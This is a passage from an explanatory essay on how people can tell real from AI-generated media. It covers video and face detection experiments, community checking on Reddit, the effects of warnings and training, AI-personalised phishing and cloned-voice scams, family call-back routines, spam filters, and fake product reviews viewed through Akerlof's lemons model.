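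Comparing two items side by side is easier than judging one alone. In *Real or Synthetic?* (2026), 36 observers compared clips in pairs and reliably picked out the synthetic one. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, people were better at spotting fakes from most generators when a real face was shown next to the fake. Outside the laboratory, people seldom have the real version for comparison.

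Most of these experiments also remove the sound, caption and account name that people would normally have, and don't let them look anything up. People who use this evidence could do better than the scores suggest, but it takes them longer.

Even when people check by eye, accepting something as real takes more work than rejecting it. In Kim and Kim's experiment, people on phones took about half a second longer to correctly recognise a real face than an AI one. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) found that people put more effort into the videos they judged real. This makes sense because a viewer can stop after spotting a flaw, such as a hand with six fingers, but may keep looking if they find none.

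### Checking one video properly

A careful check relies mostly on evidence outside the picture. For the video of the mayor and the tap water, it would go roughly like this.

- **Source.** The woman asks her brother where he got the clip and follows it back to the first account that posted it. The city's own account would be strong evidence, and an account that someone opened last week would be a bad sign. If the file still carries a record of its origin, this step is shorter.
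- **Earlier copies.** She takes a still from the clip and runs a reverse image search, which looks for the same picture elsewhere on the web. If the footage turns up in a two-year-old report about another water scare, she can stop. If nothing turns up, she has learned little, because a newly generated video has no earlier copies either.
- **Place.** She compares the room, the podium and the city seal with photographs of the town hall.
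- **Time.** She looks for anything that dates the clip, such as the weather outside the window or a poster for an event, and checks whether the mayor was in town that day.
- **Other witnesses.** A press conference normally has reporters in the room, so there should be news stories and footage from other angles. The water company should also know about it.

The time this takes varies widely. The water company's website may settle the question in two minutes, so it makes sense to start there. If nobody has an obvious duty to confirm the event, tracing the first post might take ten minutes, and matching the place and time could take an hour or more. These times are rough guesses. Even at ten minutes each, someone who scrolls past 50 clips in an evening would need more than eight hours to check them all.

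Searching for other footage or reports of an event does not depend on flaws in the picture. Better image generators make fewer strange hands, but they can't put a report of a press conference on the local newspaper's website. Some searches end without an answer, because the lack of other footage means very little if the clip shows, for example, a quarrel in a car park.

### What a community can do together

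If one person does this work and tells everyone else, the others hardly need to check. r/RealOrAI, a group on the discussion site Reddit, works roughly this way. Members post pictures and clips and argue about whether AI made them. Some posters already know the answer and want to test the others. After 12 hours a bot publishes the group's overall view and, if the poster has supplied it, the right answer.

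In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, Elmas (2026) compared the group's view with the right answer for 285 of these test posts. The group was right 72.3% of the time. It missed 24 of the 119 AI posts and wrongly called 55 of the 166 real ones AI. The posters chose items they expected to be puzzling, so this score is not directly comparable with laboratory scores.

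The group also became more suspicious over the year. Its odds of labeling a real post as AI rose by about 16% a month. It seems to have caught more of the AI posts as well, and its overall accuracy did not change significantly. It looks like the group became more willing to label any post as AI, with little change in its ability to tell real posts from AI ones. Measuring accuracy alone would not have shown this.

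Elmas also used language models to sort about 10,700 comments by the kind of reason they gave. About 70% pointed to something visible or audible in the item itself, such as a blurred hand or an odd shadow. Only about 4% reported tracing the item to its source, for example with a reverse image search or by looking up an account. In the bot's summaries of the discussions, however, tracing appeared about 21% of the time. One member who finds the original can convince the rest, so a group can benefit from a check that very few members do. The low figure for individuals may be partly due to the group's rules, which forbid giving away the answer to a test post.

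Majority verdicts also seem to be more accurate when more people explain their reasons. Among comments that gave a verdict with reasons, the majority was right on 85% of the 27 posts with at least four such comments, but on only 45% of the 20 posts with exactly three. Both figures are very uncertain because there were so few posts.

Paid crowds make the opposite mistake. In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026), researchers collected ten judgments on each of 96 videos. The workers rarely rejected authentic videos, but they missed many manipulated ones. Combining the ten judgments made the results steadier but could not catch fakes that most of the workers had missed, because it cancels out random mistakes and not shared ones. People who join a group for spotting AI probably expect to find it, while paid workers probably don't.

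Waiting 12 hours is fine for a funny clip of a bear on a trampoline, but not for a warning about drinking water. The checking also takes work, which members of r/RealOrAI do without pay. Elmas collected about 288,000 comments on fewer than 8,000 posts. Many were just chat, but that is still a lot of attention for so few pictures and clips.

### Whether warnings and lessons help

People do better when they know what to look for, so warning them about fakes seems sensible. A warning can make people better at telling fakes from real items, or it can just make them more suspicious of everything. A test that includes only fakes can't show which of these happened.

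John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow tested warnings about deepfakes in two survey experiments published in 2022. The warnings did not help people spot manipulated political videos, but made them more likely to think that the videos they watched were fake, including the real ones.

A larger set of experiments, published in 2024, found something similar for written political claims. About 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong saw a fact-check, a media-literacy lesson, a news item about misinformation, or none of these. In the United States and Poland, nearly all of these measures made people less likely to believe false claims, but most also made them less likely to believe true ones. The effects in Hong Kong were too small to be sure of. Among the Americans, only the fact-checks clearly improved people's ability to tell true claims from false. Most of the measures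 left people's trust in journalists, scientists and other institutions unchanged. Gentler versions of each measure, which avoided blaming anyone or dwelling on the threat, did no better.

Experiments with newer generators suggest that exposure alone can have a similar effect. In *Seeing is not believing*, people who first watched clearly labelled AI videos reported more doubt about the authentic videos that followed, and less confidence in their own judgment, than people who watched only authentic ones. The experiment had only 100 participants and measured how people felt, not how accurately they could tell the two kinds apart. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), some viewers said that an unaltered video had been digitally altered. Being asked the question may have suggested the idea to them, but a warning label would do that too.

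The most encouraging results come from the experiment by Guo and colleagues, who taught people what to look for. Half the participants took a general lesson, with a five-minute video and ten practice questions about the flaws of all five generators. The other half took a shorter lesson about one generator. Each person was then tested on faces from a single generator, and the second group was tested on the one they had studied. The table shows average accuracy when people judged one face at a time.

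| Generator | General lesson: before and after | Specific lesson: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD | 72.8% → 77.3% | 70.0% → 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% |

The general lesson helped people judge images from the older generators, made no difference with GPT-5 and made people worse at judging images from Stable Diffusion 3.5. For three of the five generators, including both of the newest, people who had taken it judged more real photographs to be fake than before. Perhaps they had learned a long list of possible flaws and found some of them in ordinary snapshots, which can also have blurred backgrounds and mismatched earrings. The specific lesson did not have this side effect. When 342 participants came back five months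 later, their accuracy had not fallen significantly.

People can learn to tell real from fake without becoming suspicious of everything, and they can remember how. But these lessons are hard to use outside an experiment, because photographs aren't labelled with the generator that made them and people would not know which lesson to apply. Someone would also have to write a new lesson for each new generator. Lessons about tracing a picture to its source would not go out of date as quickly, though they would take more of people's time.

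### Whether the alarm is bigger than the problem

Some researchers think people already hear too many warnings. Alberto Acerbi, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, who study how people come to believe things, argued in 2022 that false news makes up only a small part of the news most people consume. In their simulation, persuading people to accept slightly more of the reliable news they see improved the accuracy of their beliefs more than persuading them to reject false news.

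The same reasoning applies to video. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 clips are fake, and a warning raises the share of fakes people catch from 50% to 60% but also raises the share of real clips they reject from 10% to 15%. They now catch five more fakes and reject about 48 more real clips. That might be worthwhile if the fakes are dangerous and the real clips are trivial. If the real clips include evacuation notices or footage of a crime, it probably isn't, and it also helps anyone who wants to dismiss a genuine recording.

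I would not apply the argument everywhere, because it depends on fakes being rare.

The 2022 estimates covered news, and date from before anyone could make a realistic video by typing a sentence. If a third of the clips in a feed were AI-generated, a suspicious viewer would be right to doubt a clip much more often. Reliable figures for the share of AI-made clips in ordinary feeds would help a lot in settling the disagreement.

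The harm that warnings do may also be small. In the American part of the experiments published in 2024, the researchers questioned participants again a week later. By then, those who had seen a warning believed both true and false claims as readily as those who had not.

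## Scam messages and cloned voices

A scam message is harder to ignore than a video that might be fake, because it asks for a payment, a password or a click, usually soon. But the recipient can check whether her bank or her son really made that request, however convincing the message looks or sounds.

### What AI changes in fraud

Much of the older advice on scams is to look for signs of carelessness, such as spelling mistakes, a greeting like "Dear customer" or a story that would fit anyone. AI models write fluently in dozens of languages, so good spelling no longer suggests an honest sender. Speakers of smaller languages such as Finnish may have lost the most protection, because few foreign criminals could previously write those languages well. Personal details are also poor evidence of honesty, since a sender can now add them for a few cents. A message that seems written for one person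 may be one of thousands, all worded differently.

Asking the sender a question used to be a fairly good way to spot a scam, because a thief who had written to ten thousand people could not hold a conversation with each of them. A chatbot can, so Porschel Smith, the young woman who questions senders until she can tell whether someone has hacked a friend's account, may now have to question them for longer.

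AI can also imitate a particular person's voice from a short recording, such as a clip on social media. In the experiment described earlier, listeners usually took a clone for the real person, and a parent who hears sobbing over a bad phone line may do no better. Video calls can be faked too. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues.

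In 2023 Jennifer DeStefano, a mother in Arizona, told a US Senate subcommittee about a call in which she heard what sounded like her teenage daughter crying and a man demanded a ransom. While she kept the man talking, people around her contacted the family and learned within minutes that the daughter was safe. Like many such reports, hers relies on the victim recognizing the voice. It is hard to know how many of these calls use a clone, because scammers were pretending to be relatives in trouble long before AI, and a frightened parent may hear her own child in any sobbing voice.

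Researchers know much more about scam emails than about scam calls. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 56 studies of phishing text written by language models. The studies cover email, text messages, live conversation and phone calls, but only three are about calls.

### What people say they would do and what they do

A realistic test of a scam means deceiving people, so some researchers show participants messages they know are fake and ask what they would do. *Engineered Persuasion* did this with 180 US workers. Each described their job, a coworker and a project they shared, and an AI model then wrote eight phishing emails, some using more of this information than others. Participants said they would open the link 32% of the time when an email mentioned only their workplace, and 43% of the time when the model also had their name, job, coworker and project.

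These people knew that every email was simulated phishing and were answering a hypothetical question, so the percentages are a poor measure of how often they would click at work. But the reasons they gave are useful. The channel was the clearest warning sign. Of 62 comments about it, 58 were reasons for suspicion, for instance that a real request would have come by phone or in the company's chat program. About three quarters of the comments on what the email asked for were also negative. Comments about style were split almost evenly, as were comments about urgency, because real managers set deadlines too. Wrong details made some emails suspicious, such as one that told a participant to bring lesson plans to a job that didn't involve any.

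Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues asked 70 people to rate how suspicious screenshots of emails looked, from 1 to 5. Half saw AI-written phishing emails, half saw real phishing emails that people had reported, and both groups also saw some genuine emails. The reported phishing emails scored 4.44 on average and the AI ones only 2.75. The people who saw the AI emails found them slightly less suspicious than the genuine ones, which they rated 3.11. But the genuine emails came from the archive of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, and a stranger's old office email can look odd out of context. The participants were also judging messages meant for other people, and could not click on anything.

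The best evidence on what people actually click comes from Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They sent harmless phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular security training. Web searches on the employees' email addresses found public information about roughly half of them, and most of that half got an email that AI models had written using this information. Nearly everyone else got one of two generic emails. A researcher also wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

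| Type of email | Emails sent | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 100 | 24.2% |

Personal detail seems to have nearly tripled the click rate, but part of the gap may come from differences between the people who got each kind of email. Most people who got a generic email had no public information online. Among the 600 who did, 3.3% to 7.6% clicked, depending on the email and how much information about them was online. The click rate for personalised emails was somewhat less than double the rate for that group.

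People with the most public information clicked on the AI emails about half as often as the others. When the models had a lot of material, they often paraphrased it and strayed from the subject, so the emails contained fewer concrete details. People with long public profiles may also be more careful. Newer models would probably do better, since the ones tested were small enough to run on the researchers' own hardware.

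The 10% is much lower than the 54% in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, the 2024 experiment with 101 recruits. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) have since published its results in a journal, in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*. Those recruits had signed up for a study and were expecting tailored marketing emails from strangers. The university staff had received a warning and training material a week before the first email. Most people at home are in neither position, and their click rate could well be somewhere in between.

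### Why people can't stay alert

People are bad at being careful with every email if only one in a hundred is dangerous. Psychologists have known part of the reason since the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could watch a screen. Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer tick round a plain dial for two hours and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour.

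Psychologists call this fall in attention the vigilance decrement. The comparison with checking email is loose, because people don't usually watch an inbox for two hours waiting for a single event. *Human Cognition through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (2020) suggests that the decrement may make people easier to deceive, but adds that this needs more research.

People also miss more targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. After a long run of harmless items, they start to expect the next one to be harmless too. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested the effect with simulated office email. According to *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021), the participants were 30 undergraduates who had some training on phishing and knew what the study was about. Each dealt with 300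 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Each student at that rate saw only three attacks, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result fits findings from other kinds of search.

Outside the laboratory, people usually aren't looking for scams when they open their email. They want to answer a colleague or find out when a parcel is coming. *SoK* (2022), a review of research on why people fall for phishing, points out that many studies of training neglect this. It also cites evidence that general warnings lose their effect after a few repetitions.

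*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) draws on interviews with 17 employees to argue that people start ignoring security rules once the total time and disruption exceed what they consider reasonable. An employer who adds a pointless rule may therefore lose compliance with a useful one. The interviews were about workplaces, but the idea applies easily to households too. A man who has spent the morning resetting a password and proving his identity to his bank may not feel like looking up a delivery firm's number to check a message.

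NIST, the US government's standards institute, interviewed typical computer users and found that a majority had security fatigue, its term for a weariness or reluctance to deal with computer security. One said of security warnings, "I don't pay any attention to those things anymore". The 40 interviews took place in early 2011, according to BreachExchange's *How 'Security Fatigue' Affects Our Choices Online*, so people had this fatigue long before generative AI.

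People who stay wary lose genuine messages. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver* (2018), participants discarded 66% of the phishing emails they saw and 22% of the genuine ones. Those who were better at rejecting phishing tended to be worse at keeping genuine email, so some of their success probably came from discarding more email overall.

### Whether training helps

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) evaluated this training at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system in California. In 2023, the hospital system sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees over eight months. A random fifth of them saw only an error page if they clicked, and the rest saw one of four kinds of lesson.

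Employees in the groups with lessons clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average than those without lessons. The choice of email mattered far more, with about 1.8% of recipients clicking on one about their Outlook password and 30.8% on one about a change to the vacation policy. About 10% of employees clicked in the first month, but 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth, so most of those who eventually clicked did not do so in the first month. Recently completing the hospital's compulsory yearly security course made no detectable difference.

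One reason for the weak effect is that people hardly looked at the lessons. More than half of visits to the lesson page ended within ten seconds, and people formally completed fewer than a quarter of the lessons. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but people who finish such lessons may be more careful anyway.

Other trials disagree about whether training helps. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that lessons of this kind did not help and could make people more likely to fall for phishing. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) suggests that training can leave employees overconfident. But *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that simulated emails followed by immediate feedback cut susceptibility by 52% within six to eight months.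 That figure is a fall over time, and click rates at the hospital varied seventeenfold with the subject of the email. Without an untrained group that gets the same emails, it is hard to tell whether people's judgment improved or the later emails were easier to spot. I would therefore give more weight to the hospital trial.

Making people pay attention at the moment they click seems to work better. In *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025), Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues had 2,673 people in the United States, Germany and Japan manage the inbox of an imaginary office worker. When participants clicked a link, some first had to do a small task, such as retyping the name of the website it led to. With these tasks, 35% of the phishing emails succeeded, compared with 74% without them. Just showing the address again and asking for confirmation lowered the rate only to 57%.

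Each task added seven to ten seconds, and participants rejected more genuine links. Someone who opened 20 links a day would spend about 17 hours a year on these tasks. The researchers recommend using the tasks only occasionally, partly so that people don't get used to them. The study was a role-play, so participants had no real deadlines and no accounts at risk.

### Routines for families

Families don't have a security department, so police and consumer agencies give them routines to follow. Since 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission has advised people who get a distressed call that seems to come from a relative to hang up and call the relative on a number they know. The FBI has recommended since December 2024 that families agree on a secret word. The times in the table are rough estimates.

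| Routine | Time | Possible cost to relationships | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on a family password | Ten minutes once, then reminders | A son in real trouble has to pass a test | He is too upset to remember it |
| Hang up and call back on a known number | Two minutes, or much longer on hold to a bank | Cutting off someone who needs help | The relative's phone is lost or switched off |
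| Ask someone else before sending money | Minutes to a day | An older parent may feel supervised | The other person is also fooled |
| Let unknown numbers go to voicemail | A few minutes a day | A school or hospital can't get through | The call shows a familiar number |
| Post less about the family online | Very little | Distant friends and relatives see less | The information is already public |

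Calling back is probably the most useful of these, because it works however good the imitation is. If the mother reaches her son at his desk, she knows the other caller was someone else. A family password has the same advantage and also works when the son has lost his phone and is calling from someone else's. But he may have forgotten the word the family chose two years ago, and then his mother has to decide whether to refuse him.

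Both routines also remove the need to stay alert, provided the family uses them for every request of a certain kind. A mother can follow the rule "always call back before sending money" without feeling suspicious or listening for oddities in every call from her children. If such requests come twice a year and each check takes five minutes, the routine takes ten minutes a year. It is also less insulting than a check based on suspicion, because her son knows that she does it every time.

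The rule is hard to follow when someone is crying on the phone and a stranger says not to hang up. The advice makes sense, but it is based more on reasoning than on trials, and the results of workplace training suggest that telling people once won't be enough. Some families will also find it unpleasant to plan for a fake kidnapping, especially with young children.

Posting less personal information online seems a weaker defence. Czybik and colleagues recommend it, although in their experiment the people with the most information online were the least likely to click. A few facts about someone's work were enough to write a convincing email. Most people can't remove those facts without also hiding from customers or old friends, and their employer may have published them.

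### What filters and call warnings take over

Automatic filters already do far more checking than people do. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware before it reaches an inbox. In the 2024 phishing experiment, researchers wanted to use ordinary spam as a comparison but had to tone it down because email programs kept blocking it. At the hospital, staff normally exempted the simulated phishing from the mail filter. When they set up the exemption wrongly for two groups, the filter caught nearly all the messages sent to those groups.

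Filters do much worse with messages that don't resemble earlier scams. When Czybik and colleagues tested their emails on the university's commercial filter, it flagged 1 out of 3,949. They had set the filter to let the emails through during the experiment itself, but it would have stopped almost none of them anyway. Filters are good at spotting text, links and senders that have appeared in earlier scams, but AI can word every email differently. The researchers note that a filter could still have learned to look for the names of the supposed senders, which their emails had in common. Criminals who reuse names or websites will eventually make their emails easier to filter in the same way.

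Because of the prevalence effect, the more scams a filter removes, the more likely people are to miss the rest. Sawyer and Hancock call this the prevalence paradox. It reduces the benefit of filters but doesn't cancel it. Suppose a woman receives 1,000 messages, 100 of which are scams, and she falls for 20 of the scams. If a filter removes 95 of them and she becomes so trusting that she falls for half of the remaining five, she still falls for only two or three. However, those five are likely to be the best written and the most personal.

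Filters also mark some genuine mail as spam, so people have to check their spam folder now and then for a missing invoice or job offer. That is still much less work than spotting every scam themselves.

People have fewer automatic defences against scam phone calls. Phone companies block some numbers and label others as likely spam, which helps against callers who ring thousands of people from the same number. In late 2024 Google began offering a Pixel feature that uses an AI model on the phone to detect patterns typical of scams, such as a supposed bank employee asking for an urgent transfer, and sounds an alert during the call. At launch, users had to switch the feature on, so the people who most needed it may not have known about it. The feature can recognise a typical request for money but can't verify who is calling, so a mother still has to judge whether the man asking is her son and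 decide whether to hang up.

People can help filters by reporting what gets through. In the 15-month company study from 2021, employees' reports let the firm detect new phishing campaigns quickly, and staff kept reporting throughout. One person's check can then protect thousands of colleagues, as in the Reddit group. Personalised scams may weaken this defence. In *Engineered Persuasion*, when participants didn't want to open the link, they chose to report 37% of the least personal emails but only 28% of the most personal ones, which they deleted more often. A report about a personalised email is also less useful to others, because nobody else has received quite the same one.

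Since some scams will get past both the filter and the person, Czybik and colleagues emphasize limiting the damage after a click. With a second login step, for example, a stolen password isn't enough to get into an account. Banks can also limit the damage by delaying a large first payment to a new account, and they have more reason to do so where the law makes them refund victims. The delay would annoy a customer buying a car, but a mother tricked into sending money by a clone of her son's voice would have until the next morning to reach him.

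## Fake reviews and the shopper's task

A woman reading reviews of a space heater can't check whether the reviewers ever used one, because they are strangers. She can't call them the way a mother can call her son to find out whether he really asked for money.

The shopper relies on reviews because she can't inspect the heater herself. The product page shows the price, size and wattage, but not whether the thermostat works or whether the heater will last the winter. Economists call such products experience goods, because buyers learn how good they are only by using them. Reviews let her learn from people who have used the heater. They also give sellers a reason to make good heaters, since new customers can find out which ones are good.

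### When reviews stop separating good sellers from bad

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof worked out what can happen when buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. His main example is used cars, where a bad car is a "lemon". Buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and more owners decide not to sell.

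In Akerlof's numerical version, car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and buyers value it at 1.5 times its quality. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell, so the cars on offer have an average quality of 0.5 and buyers will pay at most 0.75. The same shortfall appears at every price, so nobody sells a car, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

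Suppose two sellers offer heaters that look identical online. Ann's heater costs her $35 to make and deliver and is worth $50 to a buyer. Bob's costs him $10 and is worth $15. With honest reviews, buyers can tell the heaters apart, and Ann can charge $45. Bob then buys five-star reviews until the two ratings match. A buyer now has an even chance of getting either heater, so she will pay at most $32.50, which is less than Ann's costs. Ann stops selling, and once buyers realise this, they won't pay more than $15. Each heater Ann no longer sells would have been worth $15 more to its buyer than it cost her. Akerlof counts this lost honest business as a cost of dishonesty, on top of what cheated buyers lose.

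Even imperfect reviews can prevent this. If at least 57% of the top-rated heaters were as good as Ann's, a buyer would pay $35 or more for one, and Ann could stay in business.

### The trade in fake reviews

Sellers were buying reviews long before ChatGPT. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studied private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) used records of about 1,500 products whose sellers recruited reviewers this way between October 2019 and June 2020. A seller posts a photo of the product, usually without a link, which makes it harder for Amazon to trace. A group member buys the product on Amazon and posts a five-star review, which gets a "Verified Purchase" badge because the purchase was real. The seller then refunds the reviewer through PayPal, sometimes adding $5 to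 $10.

Gandhi and colleagues estimate that, on average, 47% of these products' five-star reviews were fake, and that the fakes raised the products' ratings by 0.7 stars. They also estimate that 41% of ordinary buyers would have had a five-star experience with these products, compared with 64% for honest sellers' products.

AI changes the fake-review trade less than one might expect. A paid reviewer still has to buy the heater and get a refund, and giving away the heater costs the seller far more than the text of the review. In *Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, Osborne (2026) reports that the trade still runs largely through Facebook, alongside specialised websites that coordinate people or bots.

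AI should affect reviews more on sites where people can post without proving that they bought anything. In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) tested this with 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a site for reviewing businesses. They compared unverified reviews with verified ones in the week after OpenAI released a new model or cut its prices. Unverified reviews became slightly more negative, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings. New models caused most of the change, and price cuts had little effect.

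The researchers suggest that firms were using AI to attack competitors. On Amazon such attacks have been rare, partly because fake reviews are expensive there. But Trustpilot may have been better at removing fake praise before the researchers could count it. Some of the change could also have come from unhappy customers using a new model to write real complaints.

### How many reviews AI writes

Spero's *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* (2025) gives the most direct estimate. Spero's company, Pangram, ran its AI detector on 30,000 reviews from the first review pages of 500 Amazon bestsellers and flagged 909, or 3%. TechRadar reports rates from 1.7% for garden products to just over 5% in some other categories, based on what seems to be the same data.

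Pangram sells the detector, and the result depends heavily on the detector's error rate. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of human-written reviews, nearly 300 of the 909 would be human-written. The sample also leaves out less popular products, where a few fakes can change a rating more. It is hard to say how much the share has grown since July 2025. Lerman and colleagues could detect a change after new models came out, but they could not measure the total number of AI-written reviews. Pew Research Center (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of the webpages it sampled, but most webpages aren't reviews.

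An AI-written review can also be honest. A man who owns the heater may ask a chatbot to turn his notes into a paragraph because he dislikes writing or is reviewing in his second language. In a survey by Bazaarvoice, which sells review software, 53% of respondents said they give the AI their own notes or bullet points. And someone who has never used the heater can write a fake review without AI. A UK government study from 2023 estimated that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping sites was probably fake, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

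The Verified Purchase badge appeared on 93% of the reviews that Pangram flagged. Spero concludes that the badge is no longer a reliable sign of trust. That may be right, since the Facebook reviewers had it too. But the 93% figure is also what one would expect if most of the flagged reviews came from real customers who had help with the writing.

### Whether anyone can tell

Shoppers can't reliably recognise AI-written reviews. For *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) showed 288 UK adults 50 reviews of home and kitchen products. Half came from Amazon and half from an OpenAI model told to vary the length and include some typos. People were right 50.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. They called 35.8% of the AI reviews and 34.2% of the human ones fake. Spending longer on a review didn't improve their accuracy.

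People were most suspicious of praise. Among reviews with high ratings, they caught more of the fakes but also rejected more of the real ones. They tended to believe negative fakes, which would suit a firm that wanted to attack a competitor.

The researchers gave the same reviews to seven AI models from early 2025. The models scored between 35.6% and 50% and caught only about 9% of the AI reviews. Newer models may do much better, as they do with portraits. Purpose-built detectors can do better than general chatbots, but according to ABC News, short texts may fool some of them, and most reviews are short.

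A shopper needs to know whether the seller has bought reviews more than whether AI wrote them. In 2023, Gandhi and colleagues showed product pages to 401 people and paid them more for better estimates of the chance that each seller had bought reviews. On average they said 42% for sellers who had and 39% for sellers who hadn't. In 2024, another 100 people could also read some of the reviews, and did so 86% of the time. Those who read them gave 35.2% and 34.8%, respectively. The reviews dated from 2019 and 2020, so shoppers were already unable to spot bought reviews before AI could write them.

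### What shoppers do instead

Reading more reviews still helps shoppers learn about the product, for example that the heater is noisy, but it doesn't seem to help them spot a dishonest seller. Brett Hollenbeck, one of the economists who studied the Facebook groups, points out in Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews?* that paid reviewers have a strong financial reason to sound authentic.

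Some shoppers look for photos or the Verified Purchase badge. Both make a fake review more expensive, so they probably deter people who only want to post text. But a paid reviewer has the heater at home and can photograph it, and AI can produce a picture of a heater in a living room. Readers give verification a lot of weight. Knight, Bart and Yang (2025) found in *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content* that people rated a review lower when told AI had written it, whether or not it had. The penalty largely disappeared when they were told the review was based on a verified experience.

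A shopper looking for a heater can avoid fake reviews by asking a friend, since nobody has paid him and she can ask him questions. But he probably owns a different heater, or bought his six years ago.

She can also stay with a brand she knows. Akerlof saw brand names as one answer to the lemons problem, because a disappointed customer can punish the company by not buying from it again. Guarantees are another, because they move the risk from the buyer to the seller. Free returns work in a similar way, but they don't help if the heater breaks after the return deadline. These options take little time, but known brands often charge more.

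According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, shoppers in the study by Gandhi and colleagues often picked expensive or sponsored products as the best, although neither a high price nor a paid position is a good indicator of quality. They paid little attention to the number of reviews, but a large number is one of the better signs that a rating is credible.

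### Who gains and who loses

Gandhi and colleagues used their data to simulate Amazon with and without fake reviews. With fake reviews, sellers who bought them sold 25.4% more units and honest competitors sold 4.1% less. Total sales fell by only 0.3%, whereas the market in Akerlof's model collapses. The draft gives two figures for shoppers' losses, 15 cents and 24 cents per purchase. Shoppers bought more bad products, but honest sellers cut their prices slightly to compete.

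*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, an experiment with 10,000 people in the UK, suggests that the harm can be much larger when fake reviews directly affect a choice. Gandhi and colleagues put its estimate of the harm at 12 cents for every dollar spent. People in the experiment chose between five products at the same price, one of them inferior, so sellers couldn't compete on price.

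Neither figure includes the time people spend checking. At the average US wage used in the phishing example, one minute is worth about 58 cents. If suspicion makes the woman spend one more minute on reviews, that minute costs her more than the fakes do in the Amazon simulation. For most cheap products, she would do better to accept the occasional bad purchase. A space heater is different because a faulty one can start a fire, but a safety certificate would be better evidence of its safety than another page of reviews.

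New honest sellers have it especially hard. In the 2023 survey, people put the chance that a seller had bought reviews at 49% if the product had fewer than 26 reviews and a very high rating, and at 31% if it had equally few reviews and a low rating. So if Ann's first 20 customers all love her heater, shoppers will suspect her of cheating, and if those customers don't love it, few people will want it. She may be tempted to buy reviews to get started. Some economists have argued that fake reviews could help buyers if mainly good sellers bought them, but on Amazon the sellers who bought them had worse products.

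Honest reviewers can also lose readers' trust if they use AI to fix their grammar. Knight and colleagues used software to flag Yelp and Amazon reviews as AI-written and found that the flagged reviews received fewer "useful" or "helpful" votes.

### What marketplaces can see

Hollenbeck and his colleagues found it more useful to look at who had reviewed what than at how the reviews were worded. Sellers who recruit in the same groups end up with many of the same reviewers. If 30 people have all reviewed the same heater, phone case and dog brush, something is probably wrong. The woman could open their profiles one by one, but she would never have time to compare them with every other profile on the site. A marketplace can make that comparison automatically, and can also see when accounts were opened, how they paid and whether reviews arrived in a burst.

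Trustpilot says it removes about 6% of reviews as fake, and that its automated systems find 82% of those. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that Amazon blocked or removed more than 275 million fake reviews in 2024. These figures measure how much checking marketplaces already do for shoppers, but not how many fakes they miss.

Amazon can see that a reviewer paid for a heater, but not that the seller refunded him through PayPal. Facebook can see the groups where the seller and reviewer met. The two companies could catch more fake reviews by sharing what they know, but they would have to do so without exposing ordinary customers' payments and messages.

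A marketplace may also have mixed incentives to remove fake reviews, since it earns a commission on the sales they bring. The 2024 draft by Gandhi and colleagues says Amazon would lose a little revenue without fake reviews, but the abstract of their 2025 version says fakes ultimately harm the platform. UCLA Anderson Review says that quietly removing fakes costs the platform most in the short run, because dishonest sellers sell less and shoppers don't learn that the ratings have improved.

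### Summaries and shopping agents

Amazon has shown AI summaries of reviews since August 2023, so the woman no longer has to read many of the four thousand herself. The software finds the topics that reviewers mention most, works out whether the comments on each are positive or negative, and summarizes them in a short paragraph.

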